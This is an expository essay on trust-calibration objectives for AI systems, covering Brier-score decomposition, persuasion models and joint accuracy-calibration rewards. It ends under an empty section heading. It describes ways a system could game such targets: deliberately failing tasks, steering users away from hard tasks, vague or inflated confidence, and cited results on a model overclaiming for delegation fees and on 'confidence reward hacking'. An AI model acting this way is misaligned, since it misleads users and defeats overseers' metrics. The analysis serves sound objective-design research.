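# Degenerate ways to satisfy a trust-calibration objective

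## What a trust-calibration target asks for

Trust calibration tries to match a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other machinery that people supervise. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that answer questions, read medical images or recommend decisions. They hope that users whose trust fits the system will rely on it when it is right and check it when it may be wrong. Whether users do so depends a good deal on how a designer defines the goal.

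Early concern about trust in automation focused on accidents. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, describes pilots who failed to take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Because trust can be too high or too low, raising it is a poor design goal, and the review's advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) finds that research on calibrating trust long lagged behind research on promoting it, and grew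 steeply only between 2012 and 2022.

Some systems now try to keep trust and trustworthiness matched while they run. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of how far the user trusts it and one of how trustworthy it is. The first comes from the user's ratings and from whether the user accepts each answer. The second starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general benchmark, and then changes with evidence that a hidden human observer enters. If the gap between the estimates exceeds a threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the chatbot shows a warning, and the language model may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer.

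Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. One person in the legal group started with an estimated trust of 0.658, so the program recorded under-trust before the first exchange. Later the observer planted flaws in the answers, which lowered the machine's estimate to 0.492 while the user's stood at 0.876, a state of heavy over-trust. Some steps later, an instruction to the model to correct itself raised the machine's estimate to 0.730 and brought the gap within the threshold, but the user's estimated trust did not change at that step.

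### Trust and reliability on one scale

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Comparing trust with performance requires numbers, so here trust means the probability a user gives to the system being right on a particular task, and reliability means the actual probability that it is right. Over-trust is trust above reliability, and under-trust is trust below it. These definitions leave out part of what people mean by trust, such as their beliefs about a designer's motives, but they let us calculate the gap between trust and reliability.

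Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches automation. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with those capabilities. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A user with high functional specificity trusts one mode of a machine and not another, and a user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the machine's capability changes from moment to moment. Lee and See recommend all three together, so a target that mentions only calibration omits resolution and specificity.

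### Three versions of the target

"Trust should match reliability" can mean at least three things. Here T is the user's trust in the system on a task, R is the system's reliability on that task, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 when the system is right and 0 when it is wrong.

Average match requires only that mean trust equal mean reliability over all tasks:

E[T] = E[R]

Grouped match requires that, among the tasks to which the user gives trust v, the system be right a share v of the time:

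P(Y = 1 | T = v) = v, for every level v that the user employs

This is the usual meaning of calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies it to human judges, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* states the same condition for medical risk scores.

Task-by-task match requires equality on every single task:

T = R, always

Task-by-task match implies grouped match, which implies average match, but the reverse implications don't hold. A user who is too trusting on half the tasks and equally too suspicious on the rest can satisfy average match while being wrong on every task. A user who assigns every task the system's overall success rate satisfies grouped match, however much the success rate varies between tasks. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* explains the second case in medical terms: patients with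 different characteristics may share a predicted score, so the risk among patients with given characteristics can differ from the risk among all patients with that score.

Medical statisticians distinguish similar levels of calibration. The lowest, mean calibration, compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, as *Calibration* describes. "Moderate" calibration corresponds to grouped match and "strong" calibration to task-by-task match. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues state in the title of a 2016 abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that "strong calibration occurs only in utopia". The same difficulty applies to trust. Nobody observes a system's reliability on a single task, only whether it got that task right, so checking the match requires pooling tasks, which can test only grouped match or average match.

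### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A user who puts trust at 0.8 scores 0.04 on that task if the system is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The score is a proper scoring rule: as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, anyone who states a probability other than their best estimate makes their own expected score worse. (Developers can turn such a rule into a training reward.)

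The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives it in full. Sort the tasks by the trust the user gave them. Let level k hold a share wₖ of the tasks, at trust vₖ, and let the system be right on a share qₖ of them. The average score within that level is

qₖ(1 − vₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)vₖ² = (vₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

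Now average over the levels, and write s for the system's overall success rate. The last term becomes s(1 − s) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − s)², which gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(vₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − s)² + s(1 − s)

- Calibration error, the first sum, measures how far the success rate at each trust level lies from that level.
- Resolution, the second sum, measures how much the success rate differs between tasks the user trusts more and tasks the user trusts less.
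- Uncertainty, the last term, measures how mixed the outcomes are, and peaks at 0.25 when the system is right half the time.

Forecasters call the calibration error "reliability", but it does not measure how often a system is right. Grouped match sets the calibration error to zero and puts no condition on resolution. A user who always states s has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores s(1 − s). Any user whose resolution is smaller than their calibration error does worse than that constant guess.

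Murphy's resolution differs somewhat from Lee and See's. Suppose a user gives trust 0.51 to tasks the system always gets right and 0.49 to tasks it always gets wrong. In Lee and See's sense, the resolution is very poor, because a huge difference in capability produces only a tiny difference in trust. In Murphy's sense it is perfect, because the two trust levels completely separate success from failure, and the calibration error accounts for the whole penalty for trust values so far from 1 and 0. The difference matters in practice because relabelling the trust levels can fix this user's numbers but can't help a user who gives every task the same trust.

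The two sums can also move independently in real data. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that an earlier paper had praised for its low calibration error. On a set of images in 100 classes, the method removed more than nine-tenths of the calibration error, measured class by class, but also about four-fifths of the resolution. Accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a milder effect in 300 novices who judged the probability that images showed cancerous white blood cells. Those who had practised alongside an AI's cautious probabilities cut their calibration error by about a third, largely by giving less extreme answers. Their resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than that of the other groups. Because the novices were rating cells rather than an AI system, the experiment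 is evidence about how calibration improves, not directly about trust.

Good scores on both sums don't fully determine how useful a set of judgments is. The same paper compares two perfectly calibrated sets with identical resolution. The first consists of probabilities of 0, ½ or 1, mostly ½, and the second of probabilities of roughly 0.21 or 0.79, equally often. The first set is more valuable for deciding on an action worth taking whenever the probability exceeds ¼, but the second is more valuable if the threshold is ½. How useful a user's trust is therefore depends partly on what is at stake when the user relies on the system.

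### What a system can change, and what the definitions allow

The equation for average match contains average trust and average reliability, both taken over the task mix, which is the set of tasks that reach the system and how often each occurs. A system can therefore shrink the gap by changing what users believe, how often it is right, or which tasks reach it. Warnings and explanations are meant to change what users believe. Corrections change how often the system is right, as would deliberate mistakes. A system changes the task mix when it declines a request, passes it on or suggests a different one.

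The first two both appear in the CRiDiT logs. When the user over-trusted the machine, corrections narrowed the gap all 6 times, always by raising the machine's estimate; the user's trust also rose in 3 of those cases. Explanations that only added context narrowed it in 1 case out of 4, since they tended to raise trust that was already too high. The standard warning, shown on its own, left the user's trust unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The result for corrections is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the design always counts a correction as positive evidence. Even so, the user's trust was harder to change than the machine's estimate.

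The accepted definitions mostly do not address whether a system may close the gap between trust and trustworthiness by changing its own trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers, found many competing terms ("calibrated", "warranted", "justified" trust and others), and defined trust as appropriate when the human's belief about the agent's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. This definition does not specify which of the two should change to match the other. In their scheme, calibrated trust adds a process that corrects over-trust and under-trust over time, but they do not specify what adjusts there either. One definition they collected concerns how tasks are divided, and calls trust in a robot appropriate when people give it the jobs it does better or more safely and keep the rest.

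In practice, researchers assume that the user's trust should change to match the system. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 publications and describes adjusting users' trust to reflect the system. To be included, a study had to define the system's ability and compare trust against it, so participants had to adapt to a standard set by the experimenter. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) also calls for aligning trust with trustworthiness, and adds that distrust of an untrustworthy system is just as warranted.

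Warranted trust is the exception because it requires causation to run in one direction. Under the definition Mehrotra and colleagues take from earlier work, the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust, so a change in what the system can do would change how much people trust it. A system that adjusted its performance to match people's existing beliefs would reverse that causation. But Mehrotra and colleagues allow trust to be appropriate without being warranted, as when people trust a website because it looks polished and their trust happens to roughly match what the site deserves.

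Some accounts allow both trust and trustworthiness to change. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice if people can understand it. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, treat trust and trustworthiness as changing together and require them to match for all users and all scenarios, which is close to requiring a match on each task. They also define a system as trustworthy when it satisfies the user's requirements. Under this definition, a system that persuades users to require less becomes more trustworthy without getting better. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration partly for this reason. They argue that calibration needs a stable reference point, and that an AI system may alter the beliefs, preferences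 or goals by which its user judges it.

Common ways of measuring trust do little to close these gaps. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much empirical work still records trust as one global self-report, and a single number can show at most whether trust is calibrated on average. According to Liebherr and colleagues, the most common method checks whether people trust a more capable system more than a less capable one. That comparison cannot show whether they trust either system too much.

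This did little harm when an experimenter held the system fixed and only the participant could adapt. A system that acts on the gap can adapt too, unless its designers write a restriction into the target. It may then reach a degenerate solution, which meets the target without helping users tell when to rely on the system. Under grouped match, the simplest example is zero calibration error with zero resolution, where the user's trust is correct on average but the same for right and wrong answers.

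## Four ways to meet the target without informing the user

A system can meet any of the three versions of the target while leaving its users unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. For example, a system might face 50 easy tasks, with a reliability of 0.9 on each, and 50 hard tasks, with a reliability of 0.5 on each, so that on average it gets 70 of the 100 right. Its users start by trusting it at 0.9 on every task, which is correct for the easy tasks and 0.4 too high for the hard ones. Their calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Their Brier score is 0.25, no better than if they trusted it at 0.5 on every task.

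A designer would like these users to learn which tasks are hard, and to lower their trust to 0.5 on those while keeping it at 0.9 on the rest. This outcome, informative trust, lowers the Brier score to 0.17 and satisfies average, grouped and task-by-task match. But four other outcomes also close the gap:

- Uniform trust: the system lowers users' trust to 0.7 on every task, perhaps by attaching the same general warning to every answer.
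- Levelling down: the system's reliability on easy tasks drops to 0.5, and users who see the results come to trust it at 0.5 on everything.
- Steering: the system turns users away from hard tasks, so that only easy ones reach it and their original trust of 0.9 is correct.
- Conforming: here the users start with different beliefs. They trust the system at 0.9 on 25 of the easy tasks and at 0 on the other 75 tasks. The system then fails on those 75, which makes the users right.

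Conforming has a limiting case, in which users trust the system on nothing and it gets everything wrong.

| Outcome | Trust | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative trust | 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.5 on hard | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 70% |
| Uniform trust | 0.7 on all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Levelling down | 0.5 on all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Steering | 0.9 on the 50 easy tasks that remain | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 90% |
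| Conforming | 0.9 on 25 tasks, 0 on 75 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.0225 | 22.5% |
| Always wrong | 0 on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With conforming, the system gets 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 tasks right, so its overall success rate is 0.225. The resolution is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.225)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.225)², or about 0.152. Only the 25 trusted tasks add to the Brier score, because users are certain the system will fail on the others, and it does. The average penalty on the trusted tasks is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. They make up a quarter of all tasks, so the Brier score is 0.0225.

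Calibration error is zero in every row, so a target that requires only grouped match cannot separate these outcomes. The stricter task-by-task match excludes only uniform trust, which is too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones. Levelling down, steering, conforming and the always-wrong system all meet it. A system that can make its own reliability simple enough can easily reach this stricter match, which medical statisticians think is attainable only in utopia.

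The other columns don't identify the best outcome for users either. Conforming has the highest resolution, the always-wrong system has the best Brier score, and steering has the highest accuracy, so informative trust isn't the best on any of these measures.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Uniform trust is an old problem in weather forecasting. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call this forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows how often it rains. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, writes that the useless forecaster will only "repeat your own prior probability back to you", while the perfect forecaster states 0 or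 1 and is always correct. Both are well calibrated, and every other calibrated forecaster lies between them.

DeGroot and Fienberg rank the forecasters in between using a relation they call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if we could imitate the second one's forecasts by adding random noise to the first one's. Informative trust is more refined than uniform trust because anyone can replace the values 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.7, but nobody can recover them from a constant 0.7.

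The relation matters because it does not depend on how the listener will use the forecast. DeGroot notes that a person offered one of two calibrated forecasts should prefer the more refined one in every decision problem. However, many pairs of forecasters are not comparable, since each may be more useful for some decisions. A proper scoring rule can rank these pairs because it gives every forecaster a single score, and DeGroot and Fienberg prove that any such rule splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. A designer who dislikes uniform trust could therefore use a proper score in place of the calibration error. In the table, uniform trust has a worse Brier score (0.21) than informative trust (0.17).

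This works because both outcomes concern the same tasks and answers. Weather forecasters predicting the same days can't affect the weather, but an AI system can change how often it succeeds and which tasks it receives. If it does, the comparison no longer holds. In the Brier score, this changes the uncertainty term, s(1 − s), which is the same for all forecasters of the same weather. In the example, the term is 0.21 for informative and uniform trust, 0.09 under steering, and 0 for the always-wrong system.

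### Who gains from uniform trust

A system can have an incentive to produce uniform trust if its developer earns money from use, or if its training rewards it when people rely on it.

Suppose a user working alone has a 65 percent chance of getting each of the 100 tasks right, and so delegates a task whenever trust exceeds 0.65. With informative trust, the user delegates the 50 easy tasks and does the hard ones alone. On average, the system gets 45 right and the user gets 32.5 right, for a total of 77.5. With uniform trust of 0.7, the user delegates all 100 tasks, twice as many as before, and only 70 are done correctly.

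Uniform trust also reduces the calibration error from 0.04 to zero without changing any of the user's decisions. The user delegated everything at the original trust of 0.9 and still does.

Economists study this kind of influence as persuasion, in which one party knows more, wants the other to act in a certain way, and chooses what to reveal. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) adds a penalty for miscalibration. In its model, a platform describes products to a customer by stating probabilities, and earns something whenever she buys. The penalty is λ times the average distance between what the platform states and the true frequencies behind each statement. The platform incurs no penalty if it announces the overall average every time, because that statement is true.

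In one of their examples, a quarter of the products suit the customer. She gains 1 from a suitable product and loses 1 from an unsuitable one, so she buys only if the chance that a product suits her is at least one half. If the platform were completely honest about which products suit her, it would sell a quarter of its products. In the equilibrium that is best for the platform, it uses two descriptions, both accurate. It says that half of its products, including all the suitable ones, have an even chance of suiting her, and that the others have none.

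How often the customer acts on the favourable description depends on λ. With no penalty she never buys. If any statement led to sales, the platform would attach it to every product, and she would learn nothing from it. With λ = 1 she buys half the time after the favourable description, so a quarter of the products sell. At λ = 2 she can buy every time, because the penalty for each exaggeration then equals the platform's gain from it, and half the products sell. The heavier penalty for miscalibration makes the platform more believable, which lets it sell twice as many products as it would by being honest.

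Guo and Shmaya's general results follow the same pattern. They prove that when the platform only wants a sale, its best equilibrium is calibrated and needs only two statements, and its profit never falls as the penalty rises. With a high enough penalty, the platform can earn essentially as much as if it could publicly commit to a way of describing products. The proof of the two-statement result requires a particular family of distance measures. For at least one common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler distance, the platform's best equilibrium is not calibrated.

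If the platform instead had to call each product either suitable or unsuitable, a high penalty for lying would force it to reveal everything. Under calibration, it can state a probability for a mixed group of products, and the statement can be true without the customer learning which ones are good. Guo and Shmaya also checked a real label, "hot home," from the property site Redfin. Redfin defined a hot home as one with at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks, but 53.1 percent of the 2,150 homes with the label had an accepted offer in that time. The label fails a calibration test, but it would have passed if Redfin had labeled the same homes and given the chance as 53 percent.

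The 100-task example works the same way. Suppose users now succeed alone 75 percent of the time, and delegate when trust is 0.75 or more. With uniform trust of 0.7, they would delegate nothing. But the system can label all 50 easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones "likely right". It gets (45 + 15)/80 = 75 percent of these right, so users who learn the label's record will trust it at exactly 0.75, delegate those 80 tasks and do the other 20 alone. Trust is perfectly calibrated throughout, yet only 75 tasks come out right in total. Users would get as many right without the system, and informative trust would have given 82.5.

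### What a calibration test can and cannot prevent

Guo and Shmaya's customer knows how common suitable products are and reasons about the platform's strategy. Most users of an AI system know less and can only compare its past statements with what happened. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies this situation, with a decision-maker who keeps a record and takes forecasts at face value as long as the record looks calibrated.

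Their ten-day example is again about rain. Each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8, so an honest expert forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. These forecasts pass the test. A vaguer series of 60s and 40s also passes, because it rained on three of the five days with a 60 percent forecast and two of the five with a 40 percent forecast. A bolder series of 100s and 0s fails, because it rained on only four of the five days with a 100 percent forecast.

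In general, an expert who passes the test in the long run can merge honest forecasts into averages but cannot push them further apart. For example, the expert can forecast 60 percent on a mix of two 80-percent days for every 20-percent day. Calibrated trust on the 100 tasks can take any values between 0.5 and 0.9 that average 0.7, but it cannot leave that range unless the system changes its performance.

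Jain and Perchet give another reason to be vague. A financial platform knows whether the chance of a rising market is 5 or 95 percent. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer, looking for more information. For some weightings of these two aims, its best strategy is to say 15 or 85 percent. When the true chance is 5 percent, it says 15 percent eight times out of nine and 85 percent the ninth time, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95 percent. Both forecasts are calibrated, although the platform sometimes tells a user 85 percent when it knows the chance is 5 percent.

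Calibration still gives the user some protection. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as by repeating whichever single action would have been best. Both versions of the delegation example only meet this minimum. With uniform trust, a user who succeeds alone 65 percent of the time gets 70 tasks right, the same as by always delegating. With the misleading label, a user who succeeds alone 75 percent of the time gets 75 right, the same as by never delegating. Calibration gives neither user a reason to delegate some tasks and keep others.

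Users can fall below even this floor if the target allows some error, as the CRiDiT chatbot's threshold does. A system with the same allowance could hold trust at 0.75 on all 100 tasks, 0.05 above its real average. Users who succeed alone 75 percent of the time would then delegate everything and get 70 tasks right, five fewer than without any system. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) derives how a forecaster with its own interests should use such an allowance. For one common measure of calibration error, and when the forecaster's payoff does not depend on the event itself, the forecaster's best forecasts are too high where the true chance is high, too low where it is low, and exactly calibrated in between.

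All of this is theory, but some evidence suggests that a language model distorts its reports when it gains from delegation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a model play an agent that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told the model its true chance of success, so any distortion came from the incentive, not ignorance. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 percent of those it would probably pass. The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, not a person.

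The model overclaimed, so users who believed its claims would be badly calibrated, unlike those in the four outcomes above. But suppose users learn the model's record and discount its claims accordingly. If the system in the 100-task example claimed high confidence on all 50 easy tasks and on 28 of the 50 hard ones, it would be correct about 76 percent of the time when it claimed high confidence and 50 percent of the time when it claimed low confidence. Trust set at those two levels has no calibration error, but resolution drops from 0.04 to about 0.011. Arghal and colleagues measured a similar loss in their own game. The model's reports eliminated 68 percent of what a user could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Even for a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports, 71 percent of that loss remained, because the reports had become too vague to act on.

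Another test used real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence was higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, by 0.285 outside the game and 0.139 inside it.

### When the system changes and the user does not

Levelling down, steering and conforming leave users' understanding alone or make it simpler, and get the match by changing what there is to understand.

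Levelling down is the crudest method. The system cannot raise its reliability on hard tasks, so it can only become equally reliable on all tasks by doing worse on the easy ones. A single reliability figure is then correct for every task. A designer who tracks accuracy will notice it fall from 70 to 50 percent, but the users' Brier score stays at 0.25, where it started.

Steering is harder to judge from the scores. Users still trust the system at 0.9 and have not learned that hard tasks exist, so if one gets through, they will over-trust the system by 0.4 again. Yet the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, which is better than the 0.17 of users who can tell the two kinds of task apart. Accuracy rises to 90 percent because the hard tasks no longer count towards it. The system would have got about 25 of the hard tasks right, and whether users lose anything depends on what they do with the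 hard tasks instead.

A conforming system makes its performance match what users already believe. At the start, these users are badly wrong. On the 75 tasks where they don't trust the system at all, it would succeed 63 percent of the time at full ability. A designer would want to correct that belief. By failing on all 75, the system makes the belief true and gives up 47.5 right answers. The users' original opinion was mostly prejudice, but it now looks like an excellent guide to the system.

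*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a close parallel in medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating the patients with the worst predictions, whose tumours grow fast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner. This widens the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, so the model now separates the two groups better.

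The hospital would see nothing wrong if it checked only how well the model separates the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without unusual assumptions, and in their simulations a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm. A rise in that measure can accompany either benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whether it now treats patients with good or bad predictions. The resolution column has the same weakness. Resolution rises from 0.04 under informative trust to 0.152 under conforming, because the system has made its successes and failures more distinct. Adding a reward for resolution to the target would therefore exclude uniform trust and levelling down, but it would make conforming more attractive.

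Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it cannot have helped anyone, because if it had changed any patient's outcome, the old predictions would no longer fit. A calibration check at the hypothetical hospital would reveal the problem, since patients with fast-growing tumours would die sooner than the model predicted.

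The parallel is not exact, since doctors who withhold treatment mean no harm and act on a prediction, while the conforming system fails on tasks it could do. But both cases show how little we can learn from a good score when the prediction helps to produce the outcome. Perdomo (2025) proves an extreme version in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In his example, if the stated probability is 0.5 or less, the event's actual chance is one percentage point higher; otherwise, it is one point lower. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a value just above it can get as close as we like to perfect calibration on every reasonable test. Yet these forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and their squared error, about 0.25, is the worst possible in this setting. A forecaster who announces 0 or 1 gets an error of only 0.01, because the announcement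 makes the event almost impossible or almost certain.

### A perfect score for a system that is always wrong

The always-wrong system relies on this symmetry. When trust equals reliability r on a task, the expected Brier score is r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 0 and r = 1. A system that cannot reach perfect reliability can therefore still get the best possible score of 0 by always failing, provided users give it no trust.

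Under the formula, the incentive to fail on purpose is also strongest on hard tasks. If reliability is 0.5, any drop improves the score as long as trust drops with it. If reliability is 0.9, a small drop makes the score worse, and failing on purpose improves it only if reliability falls below 0.1. A system that improves its score in small steps might therefore start to fail on hard tasks while still doing its best on easy ones.

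Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse the same problem for language models that state a confidence with each answer. Under a pure Brier reward, a model with confidence c receives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero gets almost the highest reward available. They call this confidence reward hacking, and in their experiments models trained on rewards with this flaw sometimes learn to do this. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same flaw because it also gives its highest reward to a wrong answer with zero confidence.

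A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for someone reporting on an event. That holds here, because users of the always-wrong system are correct to give it no trust. But the rule doesn't score success higher than failure, because it was designed for people like weather forecasters, who aren't responsible for producing the events they predict.

### Penalising over-trust alone

The accidents that first drew attention to trust in automation came from people trusting machines too much, so a designer might penalise over-trust and ignore under-trust. The penalty would be the average of max(T − R, 0), where T is trust and R is reliability. The users who started with trust of 0.9 on everything incur a penalty of 0.4 on each hard task, or 0.2 on average. Informative trust reduces the penalty to zero.

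Zero trust on every task does the same, and the system can achieve it without failing at anything, by persuading people never to rely on it. They would then repeat the paper-mill operators' mistake and lose the benefit of the system's 70 right answers. Informative trust also avoids the penalty if it matches the system's reliability on each task, but nobody knows that reliability exactly, so zero trust is safer. If reliability on a task is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, trust of 0.5 incurs an expected penalty of 0.05, and trust of 0 incurs none. Complete trust in everything satisfies the opposite rule, which penalises only under-trust.

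A designer can penalize over-trust more than under-trust without creating this loophole, as long as the penalty is still smallest when trust is exactly right. For a stated confidence c, one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues study gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which is highest at c = p. When p = 0.7, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while understating it by 0.2 lowers the reward by about 0.05. Stating 0 lowers it by 0.34, more than either of those errors. In their experiments, models trained on rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily tended to be less confident than models trained on rewards that penalize underconfidence more heavily.

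## The view that accuracy and honest confidence should be rewarded together

An always-wrong system can get a perfect Brier score because the score includes no credit for being right. The most direct repair is to keep the penalty for miscalibration and also reward the system for each right answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that state a confidence with each answer.

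They wanted to fix a flaw in the usual training reward, which gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that reward a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. In their version the model answers, states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence costs 1. At zero confidence the model earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong.

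Using a single score to reward both effort and honesty is appealing for trust calibration because a designer might not need a separate rule against each degenerate solution. The designer would replace the model's confidence in the score with the user's trust. Since the theory and the experiments concern stated confidence, we first assume that users believe exactly what the model states.

### How heavily the Brier score can count

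Let k be the weight on the Brier score, so that the reward is Y − k(c − Y)². A system with reliability r that honestly states c = r is right a share r of the time and has an expected Brier score of r(1 − r). Its expected reward is therefore

r − k·r(1 − r)

The best-effort condition requires the expected reward to rise with r, so that failing on purpose never increases it. The slope, 1 − k + 2kr, has its minimum of 1 − k at r = 0, so the expected reward rises over the whole range only if k is at most 1. Damani and colleagues chose k = 1, which makes the expected reward r².

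If k is greater than 1, the system can do better on some tasks by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which always gets a reward of 0. An honest attempt at a task with reliability r has an expected reward of r(1 − k(1 − r)), which is negative whenever r is below 1 − 1/k. At k = 2, the deliberately wrong answer is better on every task with reliability below 0.5, and at k = 3 on every task below two-thirds. As k grows, the cut-off approaches 1, and the incentive approaches that of a pure Brier score, which gives a perfect score to a system that is always wrong with zero confidence.

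The logarithmic score is harsher, with a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If we add an unweighted log score to a reward of 1 for being right, the expected reward for honesty is r + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is lower than the reward for giving up when r is below about 0.65. A smaller weight on the log score lowers this cut-off but never removes it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

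Damani and colleagues prove a general rule that covers both scores. At any given confidence, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by at most the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which has no upper limit.

These cut-offs apply to a system that compares an honest attempt with giving up altogether. A system that changes in small steps responds instead to whether each step raises its score. At k = 2 and r = 0.4, an honest attempt scores −0.08, so giving up would score higher, but becoming slightly less reliable would lower the score further. Small reductions in reliability raise the score only when r is below 0.25, so training may fail to find the loophole even where it exists.

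### Conditions for any reward of this kind

Tan and colleagues generalise the argument to any pair of rewards, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.
- Proper scoring: for a true chance r of being right, the expected reward r·f(c) + (1 − r)·g(c) is highest at c = r.
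- Best effort: the expected reward for honesty, r·f(r) + (1 − r)·g(r), rises with r.

They show that proper scoring already implies interpretability, so a designer needs to check only proper scoring and best effort. Checking best effort is also easier than it looks. The slope of the expected reward for honesty is

f(r) − g(r) + [r·f′(r) + (1 − r)·g′(r)]

The bracket is zero because honest confidence maximizes the expected reward, so a tiny change in confidence makes no difference to it. That leaves f(r) − g(r), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. A proper reward therefore satisfies the best-effort condition as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is almost zero. For the weighted Brier reward, the smallest gap is 1 −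 k, so the reward only just satisfies the condition at k = 1.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted mixture of such quizzes with different thresholds t, possibly with an extra bonus for right answers. In their formula, the Brier reward at k = 1 is a mixture in which threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), so lower thresholds get more weight.

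This supports the joint reward even for someone who doesn't value calibration for its own sake. A person who relies on an answer only when its confidence exceeds t faces the same choice as the quiz-taker. People's thresholds differ because some can easily check an answer or do the task well themselves, and others can't. The joint reward rewards the model for stating a confidence that people can use whatever their threshold is.

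### The 100 tasks under the joint reward

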